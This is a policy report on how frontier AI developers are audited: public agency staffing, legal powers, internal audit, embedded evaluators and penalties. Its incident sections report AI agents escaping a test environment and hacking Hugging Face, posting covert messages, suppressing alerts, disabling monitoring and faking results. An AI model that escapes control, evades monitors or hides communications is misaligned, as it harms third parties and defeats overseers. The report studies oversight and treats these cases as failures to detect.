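Audits of frontier AI developers depend heavily on judgement. Supplier factories that paid for their own audits got reports with fewer violations. Stein and colleagues propose that the public body accredit private auditors and penalise poor auditing, which helps only if the body has enough staff to re-check their work.

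A larger limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they recorded who does the auditing in each industry but did not measure whether the audits work. They assumed that a system is effective when the type of auditor suits the industry, but aviation, one of their two closest models for AI, produced the 737 MAX. Some of the ratings are also crude. For example, they measured public attention by counting Google News results.

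### How many auditors it would take

Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. They counted the people who do similar work in other industries and adjusted for the size of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion.

| Industry | Public audit staff | Staff after scaling to the AI industry |
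|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

The results for the three most critical industries range from 100 to 2,000, so "hundreds" is a rough guess. The nuclear figure is high because those 40 people oversee a very small market, worth less than $1 billion as implied by the scaling. The method would also double the number of auditors whenever AI revenue doubled, even if developers released no more models. The researchers call their numbers a first approximation and acknowledge that revenue may not reflect the need for audits.

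Another approach is to calculate the workload. The example below uses their estimate that examining a single threat may take up to a dozen auditors. The other numbers are illustrative assumptions.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 6 |
| Major releases per developer each year | 4 |
| Risk areas tested per release, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons | 4 |
| Auditors per risk area | 12 |
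| Weeks per risk area | 4 |
| Working weeks per auditor each year | 46 |

The number of full-time auditors is then

(6 × 4 × 4 × 12 × 4) ÷ 46 = 4,608 ÷ 46 ≈ 100

If teams of six were enough, the agency would need 50 auditors. But the total covers only tests of new releases and excludes managers, lawyers and support staff. Checking each developer's internal models every quarter, with the same teams working for two weeks instead of four, would take another 50 auditors. Two resident auditors at each developer, as at nuclear plants, would add 12 more. Audits of training, governance and security would require additional staff.

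An average also understates the staff needed in busy periods. A hundred auditors make up eight full teams, enough to examine two releases at once. If three developers released models in the same month, the agency would need 12 teams, or 144 people. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms whom the agency can call on at such times.

### What public bodies have now

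The main US body for this work is CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. That ratio implies a UK budget of about $80 million. If each auditor cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISSI's whole budget would pay for 40, with nothing left for computing.

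The EU's AI Office employs about 125 people, as The New Indian Express reported in October in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* These staff also work on issues other than safety, such as copyright. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about a third of the number of auditors in the example.

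These bodies also differ in what they can legally demand.

| Body | Documents | Access to test a model | Power to keep a model off the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Voluntary | Voluntary | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Voluntary | None |
| EU AI Office | Compulsory | Compulsory | Yes, within the EU, in serious cases |
| California's agencies | Compulsory summaries and incident reports | None | None |

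#### The United States and Britain

CAISI used to publish some of its results but has stopped, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. In September 2025, for example, it reported that AI agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. ABC News also reports that the centre has no permanent head. A director appointed in April lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

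The UK institute relies on developers' cooperation too, but it has more money and has kept reporting in public. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it said it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. The institute has no legal powers, so a developer that disliked such findings could stop providing access.

#### The European Union

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. It can require a developer to produce documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that the Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, including those a developer builds on its own model. But many developers have their main offices in the United States, where EU officials can't enter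 a building on their own authority.

The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. It asked leading developers about cybersecurity and safety, and others about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mondaq says the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If so, most companies in this first round had to answer questions about copyright rather than safety.

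In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the safety requests. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the Commission had found their voluntary accounts of the attacks during testing insufficient. It had not established any breach at that point. A Commission spokesman told reporters that the law had already forced companies to hand over information but would not say what they had disclosed, so outsiders can't judge how much the office has learned.

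It is also unclear whether the law covers those attacks. Four members of the European Parliament argue that it does not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission says it can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU market. Kwon and Casper think the law probably covers models in regular internal use, because it refers to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". But they point out that a developer must submit a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. Until then, the office mostly sees a general description of the company's safety procedures.

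A legal right to test a model doesn't guarantee prompt access either. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after the US government issued export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

#### California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, deals with internal deployment more directly than EU law does. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

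The state receives the company's conclusions but not the test data behind them, and it has no independent way to check those conclusions. The law requires developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but it does not define "extensively". Developers do not have to register, so the state has to work out which companies the law covers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules but adds registration and a 72-hour deadline for reporting most incidents.

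The quarterly summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell what California has learned from them. The Office of Emergency Services, which mainly responds to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, must publish an anonymised report on AI incidents each year from 2027.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would go further by letting the Department of Energy ask developers for code, training data and the model itself. A developer that refused could not release the model. But the ban would not stop a company from using the model internally, and the department could only ask for models it knew existed.

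### Why direct audits are feasible but difficult

A government could audit frontier developers directly with a small staff because there are so few developers. The 100 auditors in the example would be less than 3% of the number the US government already employs to check defence contractors' bills. A levy on AI developers could pay for the audits. A similar levy, which funds inspections of US audit firms, raises about thirty times CAISI's budget.

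Qualified auditors are hard to recruit because people who can examine a model's internals can usually earn far more at a developer than in the civil service. Auditors who hope to work for a developer later may also hesitate to criticise it now. A public audit agency could pay more than normal government salaries or borrow experts for fixed periods, but borrowed experts may have ties to the companies they examine.

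Audits may also take too long to be useful. Engineers may retrain an internal model several times during the four weeks a team spends testing it. An auditor with continuing access to the model and its logs would keep up more easily than one who starts over at each visit.

Auditors need to keep some material secret. A report on how to get round a model's safeguards could help an attacker, and test questions lose their value if they end up in the next model's training data. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend security clearances for auditors who examine the internals of highly capable models. But clearances take time, exclude many foreign experts, and make it harder for anyone outside the government to notice a bad audit.

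Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps to set the threshold and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu objects that no qualified outsider can catch the agency's mistakes. She proposes bringing in research centres that already do classified work for the government and take no money from AI developers. That would make errors easier to find, though it would take some extra time. But the centres depend on government contracts, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agencies.

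### Political control

Officials have asked CAISSI to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters reply that the centre might gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

Both could be right. A centre with $10 million and no permanent head could use a powerful supporter, and nobody has shown that the White House has changed a finding. But the government treats leadership in AI as a national goal, so it has reason to want good news, and a director who can lose the job in days is poorly placed to deliver bad news. Regular publication would offer some protection by letting outsiders notice if the centre suddenly became more lenient or stopped testing a particular company's models,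 but CAISI has stopped publishing.

A fixed term for the director, a budget funded by a levy and a legal duty to publish at least a summary of each audit would make political pressure harder to apply, but would not prevent it entirely. The board that inspects US audit firms is funded by a levy and publishes its findings, yet its political overseers replaced nearly all of its members.

### When a review deadline passes

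Executive Order 14409 asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected "trusted partners". The arrangement is voluntary, so a developer can proceed with the release after that period even if the government has not finished examining the model.

Suppose an agency has 36 auditors, as many people as the EU's evaluation unit, and each release needs four teams of 12 for four weeks, one team for each risk area. The agency can form only three teams, so when the 30 days run out, it has examined three risk areas and barely started on the fourth. If a second developer submits a model in the same month, the agency has nobody left to test it.

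If the law treats the agency's silence at the deadline as approval, the model goes on sale and the public bears the risk of any problems the missing tests would have found. The developer also gains from delay, because handing over the model on day 10 leaves the auditors only 20 of the 30 days. The law can prevent this by starting the review period only when the agency has received everything it needs.

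If the agency's silence counts as refusal, the developer and customers who might benefit from the model have to wait. This gives companies a reason to support more staff for the agency, but also to lobby for weaker tests. An agency with a queue of finished models would face pressure to delegate the work to the developers, as the FAA did with aircraft manufacturers.

A compromise is to allow a limited release, for example to a small group of customers under close monitoring, while the audit continues. The agency would need the power to withdraw the model if the remaining tests went badly, and withdrawal becomes harder once businesses depend on the model. EU law does not require approval before release, so the AI Office does not have to finish an audit by a release date, but it has to act after customers have started using the model.

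Under any of these rules, an agency short of staff will be tempted to finish on time by testing less, as the Defense Contract Audit Agency did. Its report should therefore list what it did not test, so that nobody assumes an untested risk was cleared. Delaying release also does not limit internal deployment, so the developer's own staff can keep using the model during the audit.

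## Internal compliance and outside evaluators at AI developers

Public bodies have too few auditors to follow everything a frontier developer does. Most of the checking falls to the developer's own staff and to outsiders the developer lets in. A report of a serious problem may have to pass through several of these people before it reaches a government.

Suppose an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction, gets out of a closed test environment. Someone on the safety team has to notice this in the logs. The team then decides whether the incident requires action under the company's safety framework, its written account of the risks it tests for and how it will respond. An internal audit unit, if the company has one, later checks whether the team followed the framework and reports to a board committee, which can order managers to fix the problem.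 An outside evaluator may test the fix, and the company or the evaluator may inform a public authority.

If the safety team, the internal auditors, the board committee and the outside evaluator each pass on 80% of the serious problems that reach them, 41% of those problems (0.8<sup>4</sup>) reach the authority. A separate route from employees to the authority that alone carried 40% of problems would raise the total to about 65%. This estimate assumes the two routes fail independently, which is optimistic because a manager who discourages employees from raising problems can weaken both.

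### Internal audit

The people who design a developer's safety tests are badly placed to judge whether those tests are good enough. Internal auditors, whom banks and listed companies commonly employ, can give the board a second opinion. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain how frontier developers could use them too. The researchers found little evidence that developers' existing checks go beyond narrow technical questions to how companies make and enforce safety decisions.

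They divide the possible work into three levels.

| Level | Example of a question | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the filter against dangerous answers hold up under attack? | Fast | High |
| System | Would the company notice somebody misusing an unreleased model? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Can an executive overrule a decision to delay a release? | Slowly | Low |

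These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements from a developer. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but someone can still steal a model that passes one. Governance audits are cheap and stay useful for longer, although a company can pass a weak one with documents that nobody follows.

Model, system and governance audits work best together. If a framework requires that a bad test result stop a release, a model audit can check the test, a system audit can check whether the result reached the people who release models, and a governance audit can check whether somebody could release the model anyway.

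Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an auditor who examined one model a year would miss roughly two out of three releases. They recommend different schedules for different controls. For example, a developer might review its board procedures once a year but monitor access to its models continuously.

A developer could employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or appoint a chief audit executive who brings in specialists. The researchers favour the last option because the company can keep its most sensitive material among a few insiders while outsiders do some of the testing. The chief audit executive usually proposes a yearly plan for the board to approve.

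Reporting to the board protects internal auditors only if the board will stand up to the chief executive. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that real independence may be hard to preserve at a fast-moving company run by its founders. The auditors also remain company employees, like the Boeing staff who did work on behalf of the aviation regulator. But internal auditors have the advantage of not needing to negotiate for access each time they want to examine something.

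### Assurance levels

Outsiders need a way to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and its conclusions mostly cover a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, such as showing auditors a safer model than the one its engineers use.

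Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Even at level 2, a company could still be deceiving its auditor.

They also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. For example, a conclusion about a model's safeguards might depend on the model having no internet access, and would expire the day an engineer connected it. The auditor would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance, and would return after a major release or a serious incident.

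The researchers would leave this work mostly to private auditors, because they don't want the public to rely entirely on governments having enough expertise and staff. A non-profit body modelled on the board that inspects US audit firms would supervise the auditors. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. To keep auditors independent, the researchers suggest disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor.

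This is a reasonable division of labour, but the board the paper takes as its model has lost much of its political support. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would probably get some of the work. That is a reason to want evidence from trials, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The top two levels have not yet had any trials.

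### What each rule delegates

California's SB 53 leaves most oversight to developers. A large developer must write, publish and follow its own safety framework. It assesses its own models and must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't have to hire any. It must also give its staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as trusting companies to manage risk while letting the government verify their claims. So far California has relied more on trust than on verification, since it receives summaries without the underlying test data. According to the study, the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow California's approach.

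Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with the auditors themselves. SB 813, as introduced, would have had the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken complaints about them.

In Europe, developers can use the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the code must assign someone to check how it manages the largest risks and have the results reported to its board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues point out that the company needn't choose an outsider. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code also calls for "appropriate"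 access for external evaluators but doesn't define the term. They report that evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time.

| Rule | Work it delegates | Who does the work | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Writing the framework, assessing risks, reporting incidents | The developer | Receives summaries and reports, and can sue |
| SB 813 (2025 text) | Certifying models | Private organisations | Approves the organisations |
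| AB 1405 (2025 text) | Auditing AI systems | Private auditors | Keeps a register and takes complaints |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | The developer | Registers developers and receives reports |
| EU code of practice | Assessing risks and checking how the company manages them | The developer, reporting to its board | Can demand documents and test models under the AI Act |
| White House accord | Internal controls and independent assessment | The developer, a board committee and an outside auditor | Has no legal power to enforce it |

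Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and companies have considerable freedom in how they meet it. OpenAI says its agreements with evaluators of its own choosing support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### What the 2026 incidents show about detection

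In July, OpenAI agents escaped a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs an online platform for sharing AI models and data. According to a complaint California later filed against OpenAI, about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

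The delay before the public hears of an incident has two parts:

total delay = time until the developer finds out + time until it tells others

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face reported a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Nine of the ten days between the start of the attack and the announcement had passed before OpenAI reached this conclusion. A stricter reporting deadline would have sped up the announcement by at most a day, whereas better monitoring might have stopped the attack.

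| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20, four days after Hugging Face reported a break-in | July 21 |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | July 30 at the latest | July 30 |
| Unauthorised access linked to OpenAI's systems | Various dates | By about October 1 | OpenAI said around October 1 that it had notified more than 100 organisations |
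| OpenAI loses control of agents during tests, as California alleges | Various dates | Before it spoke to the state's investigators | OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases and the public of 27 |

The figure of 100 organisations comes from Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), which adds that a notice didn't always mean anyone had accessed confidential information.

For Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, up to four months passed between the earliest breach and the announcement. If the company discovered the breaches in late July, its monitoring had missed them for months, but if it knew about them in April, the monitoring worked and the disclosure was slow. The announcement date doesn't show which happened, so a reporting rule should also require developers to report when a breach was discovered and by whom.

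Hugging Face noticed its own break-in because it had security staff and an obvious reason to look, and smaller organisations may have neither. ITPro reports that the incident prompted a wave of admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. Companies may have searched their old records only after an embarrassing case, or they may have already known about the earlier incidents and decided to disclose them. Either way, routine checks do not seem to have been enough to make those incidents public.

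California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In a letter published by Capitol Releases (2026), a senator asked the company how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that agents posted on public websites over several weeks.

In early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This makes oversight harder than at a factory, where solvent vapour can't switch off the meter on the stack. The probability of detection may fall as the models improve, even if the company keeps the same monitoring staff.

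If California's numbers are right, the public had heard of only about a third of the incidents OpenAI acknowledged to investigators. No court has tested the allegation, and the two counts might be based on different definitions of an incident. OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major developer has found. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and more monitoring.

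#### Why the cases can't give a detection rate

We can't tell from these cases how often internal compliance works, because the list omits incidents that nobody discovered and may omit problems that safety teams stopped early. A developer that reports 80 incidents may have had 90 in total, or 800. Ranking companies by the number they report would also penalize those that search hardest.

A second search of the same records would help. Suppose a developer finds 80 incidents, and an evaluator who searches independently finds 20, of which 16 are already on the developer's list. The developer has found 80% of the evaluator's cases, which suggests a total of

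80 × 20 ÷ 16 = 100

The estimate would be too low if both searches missed the same well-hidden incidents, as they might if agents had altered the logs. But it would give a board or an authority some idea of how much the safety team overlooks.

#### Which incidents a company has to report

SB 53's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, so an incident the developer never discovers goes unreported. The law also defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts when it causes death or injury, which does not describe the Hugging Face attack. Deception by a model to get round its developer's controls can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the definition covers the attack. California's suit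 relies on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI allowed an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR sent two of its own staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit. They initially had two days on site, and two further invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

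METR's report described more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To read everything on site in six eight-hour days, three people would together have had to read almost 500 items an hour. The investigators gave much of the analysis to other AI agents and acknowledged that these had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

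The investigation still gave the public far more information than it had before, but OpenAI set the investigation's limits. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The article argues for a regulator that can compel developers to hand over evidence.

METR wants developers to track all such incidents and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 cases across major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. It asks for permission to run the models involved and examine their training data, since logs may show what an agent did but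 not why.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing embedded evaluators at AI companies permanently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

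Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

- In the lowest tier, an evaluator studies a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report on these terms.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to removals that they can challenge in public.
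- METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier, which adds access close to an employee's.

Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company compares the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of stationing examiners in the largest banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic can choose its examiners and end their stay.

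Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objects that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. If all six work there full time, they have about 9,600 hours a year, three times what two resident inspectors can give a nuclear plant. But a nuclear plant changes slowly, and its inspectors work from detailed rules and decades of experience, while METR's staff have to invent many of their tests as they go.

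### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The terms differ a good deal between the four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which employees they can question |
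| METR | The alignment and monitoring of models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site, with access to approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish |

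Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the pilot's scope and conditions before the work began, so readers can compare the eventual report with what Transluce was supposed to examine. Some of the work will involve models before release, because it covers reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives a score for the results.

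Goodfire's role is the least like an audit, because it will use its own software to help OpenAI debug and improve its models. That may well make the models safer, but an organisation that helps to train a model has a stake in saying the training went well. Pentagon auditors had the same problem when they approved billing procedures they had helped a contractor write.

Apollo can question employees on OpenAI's list. If somebody who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can publish what an employee told them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,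 the blogger thezvi quotes these terms and welcomes the choice of evaluators, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

Many AI safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Those messages would show what staff tell one another when no evaluator is present. OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

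The list of approved employees seems to me the most damaging restriction. 

An evaluator may most need to meet an employee who doubts a safety claim, but Apollo has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with an employee who isn't on the list.

### The October dismissals

At the start of October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

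All three had pressed OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and researchers used this written reasoning to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A different architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Balesni proposed that companies agree to avoid such designs. He says he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it.

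On September 1 a news site published a story about the design of OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI looked for the source and asked to see the researchers' private messages with Greenblatt. Some of the researchers had set the messages to disappear.

OpenAI says its investigation found a "significant breach of trust" and violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and says it has never dismissed anyone for that. It told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

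The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

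Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders can't check either account. OpenAI has good reason to protect trade secrets and keep the details of a personnel case private. But OpenAI itself investigated the case, decided it and described the result. An independent investigator with access to the messages could establish whether the researchers broke a rule, and whether the company enforces that rule equally against employees who haven't criticised it.

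The dismissals, even if justified, may discourage other employees. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also protect the company, because an employee who ignored them would have less of an excuse.

California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority over the matter, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. An employee who tells an evaluator about a danger therefore depends mostly on the contract between the evaluator and the developer for protection.

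### Who pays and who controls access

According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes the incentive that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat, where plants paid the auditors who passed them. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months during 2026.

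METR still depends on developers such as Anthropic for access, even if donors pay its researchers' salaries. A developer that resented a published finding could offer METR narrower terms next time or invite another evaluator. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on.

Critics describe the likely result as capture. The developer picks the evaluators, sets their questions and decides whom they can meet. Evaluators who want to return learn to ask for less. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI and its evaluators call the assessments "collaborations", and that OpenAI itself admits METR's will be narrower than METR wanted. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

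People also move between the organisations involved. METR has since hired Greenblatt. Of the people who wrote or advised on Singer and colleagues' study of California's law, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the state agency that receives developers' reports. Not many people have the necessary skills, so a ban on such moves would leave few evaluators. Waiting periods and public disclosure are more practical.

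METR's record is the best evidence against the charge of capture. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that a certain catastrophic risk was very low. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. METR's *Updates* also lists two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outside researchers attacked the systems that monitor internal AI agents. They found new weaknesses both times. The Journal reports that OpenAI removed some of the findings from what METR could publish about the OpenAI exercise.

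For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined models that participating companies had shared, and judged that AI agents inside those companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. An evaluator trying to please the companies would be unlikely to write that. But the companies had volunteered, and they might behave differently when a finding threatens a major release. Nobody can yet compare them with companies that were required to take part.

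A government could make outside evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill without doing the evaluations itself. It could set minimum terms for access, choose the evaluator from an accredited list, and forbid a developer to end the arrangement early. There may be too few qualified organisations to assign them at random, as in Gujarat, but four or five would be enough for an authority to have a second evaluator re-check part of the first one's work.

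Model architecture is the hardest material to deal with. Anthropic withholds it from METR because of the high risk of leaks, and OpenAI suspected its own researchers of leaking information about it. The worry is justified, since METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the architecture also determines how much of a model's reasoning people can read, so an evaluator who can't see it may be unable to judge whether next year's models will be harder to monitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing such secrets to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

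## Fines and prosecution for AI developers

Embedded evaluators can publish what they find at a developer, but they can't fine it or charge anyone with a crime. Under the new AI laws, state attorneys general can seek fines and the European Commission can impose them. Prosecutors decide whether to bring criminal charges, and they mostly have to rely on laws written before AI agents existed.

### What the AI laws penalise

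| Law | Maximum penalty | Who brings the case | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General | January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General | January 2027 |
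| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | August 2026 |

A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, lists much the same violations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the final text of SB 315, also penalises a developer that doesn't get an independent audit. The audit requirement starts in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

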